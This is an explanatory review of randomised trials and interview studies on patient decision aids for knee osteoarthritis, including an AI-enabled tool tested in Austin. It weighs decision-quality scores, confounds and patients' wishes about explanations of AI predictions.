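Researchers have tested the tool in two randomised trials at the same clinic in Austin, Texas. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) analysed 129 patients, and Jayakumar and colleagues published a trial of 201 in 2025. In both, one group received the whole tool before seeing the surgeon and the other received only the educational part.

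| Result | 2021, whole tool | 2021, education only | 2025, whole tool | 2025, education only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision quality (0 to 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Gave the top score for shared decision-making | 88% | 53% | 68% | 59% |
| Treatment matched stated preference | 76% | 64% | 91% | 76% |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |

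The improvement in decision quality was statistically significant in both trials. The difference in shared decision-making was significant only in the 2021 trial, and the difference in matching treatments only in the 2025 trial. The differences in surgery and consultation length could be due to chance in both.

"Decision quality" here means only a score from five questions about the consultation, such as whether the patient had a choice, how far she and her clinicians discussed the reasons for and against surgery, and whether they asked what she preferred. The researchers left out the questionnaire's knowledge test, partly to spare patients a long list of questions, so the score measures how patients remember the conversation rather than how well they understood their options.

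The shared decision-making score also comes from patients, who rate how much effort the clinic made to help them understand their condition, listen to what mattered to them and take that into account. Surprisingly, this score hardly moved in 2025, while the decision quality score improved clearly. One reason may be that more than half of the patients without the full tool gave the top mark for shared decision-making, which left little room for improvement. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the decision quality questions are also more specific to knee treatment.

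Whether patients get the treatment they prefer seems to be the measure closest to this inquiry's question, but a preference for a treatment is not the same as a priority. A woman who wants surgery because she believes exercise would wear out her knee counts as a match if she has surgery. A better measure would start from what she cares about and check whether she understood the options.

### Better knees without more surgery

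The most surprising result of the 2025 trial was that patients who used the whole tool later reported better knee health than those who received education alone. Patients rated their knee health from 0 to 100, and both groups began below 40. After three months the groups were still close, at 51.4 with the whole tool and 48.3 with education alone. By six to nine months, the whole-tool group had reached 69.5 and the education group was at 47.0.

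Extra operations can't explain this gap of more than 22 points. About 10 more patients in every 100 had surgery in the group with the whole tool, so each extra operation would have had to add over 200 points on a 100-point scale. Jayakumar and colleagues also report that patients in this group did about equally well with and without an operation. The researchers suggest that the tool made people more engaged, gave them better expectations and helped them keep to their treatment plans.

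That would be a remarkable effect for something patients read before one appointment, especially as nearly all of it appeared after the third month. In the 2021 trial, the advantage at four to six months was only about 5 points. Patients and surgeons knew who had received the whole tool, and patients rated their own knees, so expectations may have influenced the scores. Patients with the whole tool also regretted their decision less at six to nine months, but people whose knees feel better have less to regret, so this is not separate evidence that they decided well.

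### Whether the predictions helped

Even if the tool improved decisions, the trials can't show which part of it was responsible. Unlike patients who received only education, those who received the whole tool answered questions about their preferences, saw personal predictions, and had a surgeon who had read a report of their answers and predictions. Simply asking patients what they want and showing the surgeon their answers might have produced most of the effect.

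An older trial makes this plausible. In Canada, Stacey and colleagues tested a decision aid that contained no AI. Patients watched a 50-minute video at home, read a booklet and answered questions about what mattered to them, and the surgeon received a one-page summary of their answers. Stacey and colleagues counted a decision as good only if the patient scored at least 66% on a knowledge test and made the choice that the equation described earlier predicted from her stated priorities. By this stricter standard, 56% of patients with the aid made a good decision, compared with 25% of those without it.

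The comparison group in Canada received only a hospital booklet on preparing for and recovering from surgery, which didn't cover the surgery's benefits, harms or alternatives. This was a weaker comparison than the education module in Texas. Before seeing the surgeon, 30% of the patients who had used the Canadian aid were unsure which treatment was best, compared with 14% of the others. Becoming unsure may have been an improvement for patients who had been confident for bad reasons.

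To find out what the predictions add, researchers could give everyone the education and the preference questions, and give the predictions only to a random half. The trial would also need to check whether the predictions were well calibrated. Nobody has published a peer-reviewed account of how the developers built and validated the model, as Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge.

There are other reasons for caution. The clinic is unusual in offering physiotherapy, weight management and behavioural support in one place, and the two surgeons in the 2025 trial supported shared decision-making and knew which patients had the whole tool. Two of the researchers helped develop the tool. They have no personal financial interest in it, but their university has a royalty agreement with the company that sells it. Jayakumar and colleagues also mention a Canadian tool that gave patients and surgeons individual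 predictions for knee replacement. It improved decision quality, mainly by increasing patients' knowledge, but a further trial found no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction or quality of life.

### A trial during the consultation

A Danish trial without AI shows that decision aids do not always make a measurable difference. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to use a printed decision aid or to hold their usual consultations. Their 581 patients had severe osteoarthritis of the hip or knee. Surgeons with the aid had three hours of training in the three-talk model and used cards to go through the benefits and harms of each option with the patient.

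A good decision in this trial meant that the patient was well informed and received the treatment she preferred. The rate of good decisions was 43% with the aid and 44% without it. Consultations with the aid took about four minutes longer. The trial also used the same kind of five-question score that was the main result in the 2025 Texas trial. The score was 3.3 points higher with the aid, with a plausible range from 1.5 points lower to 8 points higher. In Texas, the difference was 13 points, with a plausible range from about 5 to 20.

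The larger difference should not be credited to AI, because the studies differed in too many other ways. The Texas patients had time with the tool before they met the surgeon, while the Danish patients first saw the cards during the conversation. Most of the Danish patients had already tried other treatments and arrived with a firm preference, usually for surgery. Pedersen and colleagues call the result inconclusive, since nobody has established how large a difference in these scores would matter to patients.

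Their definition of a good decision automatically counted patients who were unsure what they preferred, about one in seven, as not having received their preferred treatment. An aid that left more people unsure by making them think again, as the Canadian one may have done, would therefore score lower.

The aid may still have affected what patients did. At first, 65% of patients with the aid had surgery scheduled, compared with 87% of the others. By six months, 79% and 88% had had surgery, a difference that could be due to chance. Surgeons recruited their own patients after learning which group they were in, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

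### What patients want explained

None of these trials asked patients whether they wanted to know how a prediction came about. *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, by Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues, reports interviews with 21 outpatients at a Swiss hospital about imagined uses of medical AI, and with 21 professionals who work with it. Many patients felt unable to judge such systems and preferred to leave that to their doctor. Some doubted that an explanation, even from their doctor, would make them feel more secure. Several professionals had similar doubts, and one thought that people who know less about AI may trust it more.

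This seems to count against the idea that patients need a model they can understand. But Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues warn that leaving everything to the doctor may not be a free choice. Patients who think AI is inevitable and beyond their understanding have little reason to ask questions. When asked how hospitals should introduce AI, one patient wondered whether patients had any right to a say.

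People also distinguish between understanding a system and controlling how doctors use it. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) summarises interviews in which people who had undergone bowel surgery were asked about software that makes predictions during an operation. They saw the software as an adviser, not a leader, and wanted surgeons to be free to depart from its recommendations. They also wanted the conversation to reflect how involved each of them wished to be. British patients in another study wanted to choose whether doctors used AI at all and to be able to contest its decisions.

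A patient can have all of this without learning which features a model used. But if she trusts her surgeon to overrule the software when necessary, the surgeon needs some way to tell when it is necessary. Patients who leave the matter to their doctors therefore rely on them either to have solved the problem of shared concepts or to have good evidence that they don't need to.

There is little direct evidence on any of this. Of the 78 studies that Giorgetti and colleagues reviewed, 30 were conceptual papers and only 6 were experiments. Interviews record what people expect to want, and someone with no interest in an explanation of AI in general may feel differently when a computer predicts that surgery is unlikely to help her.

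### The grade behind the prediction

The Texas trials come closest to testing whether patients can use a prediction that nobody has explained in terms of image findings. Patients received probabilities from an algorithm that combined many inputs in a complicated way, and they reported better conversations than patients who received only education. This fits the view that a tested prediction is enough, though the predictions may not have caused the benefit.

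But the trials don't show that an image model can do without clinicians' concepts, because none of them used a model to interpret images. A person had graded each X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and a surgeon who doubted the grade could check the X-ray for bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. If an AI model had assigned the grade by relying on a shortcut, the mistake would slightly change the percentage the patient was given, and neither she nor the surgeon would see anything unusual about it.

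Those who want to build in patients' values from the start can point to the questions about preferences, which may account for much of the tool's effect. They could also object that the developers decided what counted as a benefit. The tool predicts improvement in a general knee score, so a woman who mainly wants to kneel in her garden, or to return to a particular job, gets no forecast of that.

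The developers would not need another trial to find out how much the grade affects the predictions. They could swap grades 3 and 4 in the Texas patients' records and run the model again. If a patient's predicted chance of improvement moved from 70% to 71%, it would hardly matter to her who had graded the X-ray, or how. If it moved to 85%, a mistake about her bone spurs could decide whether she had the operation.
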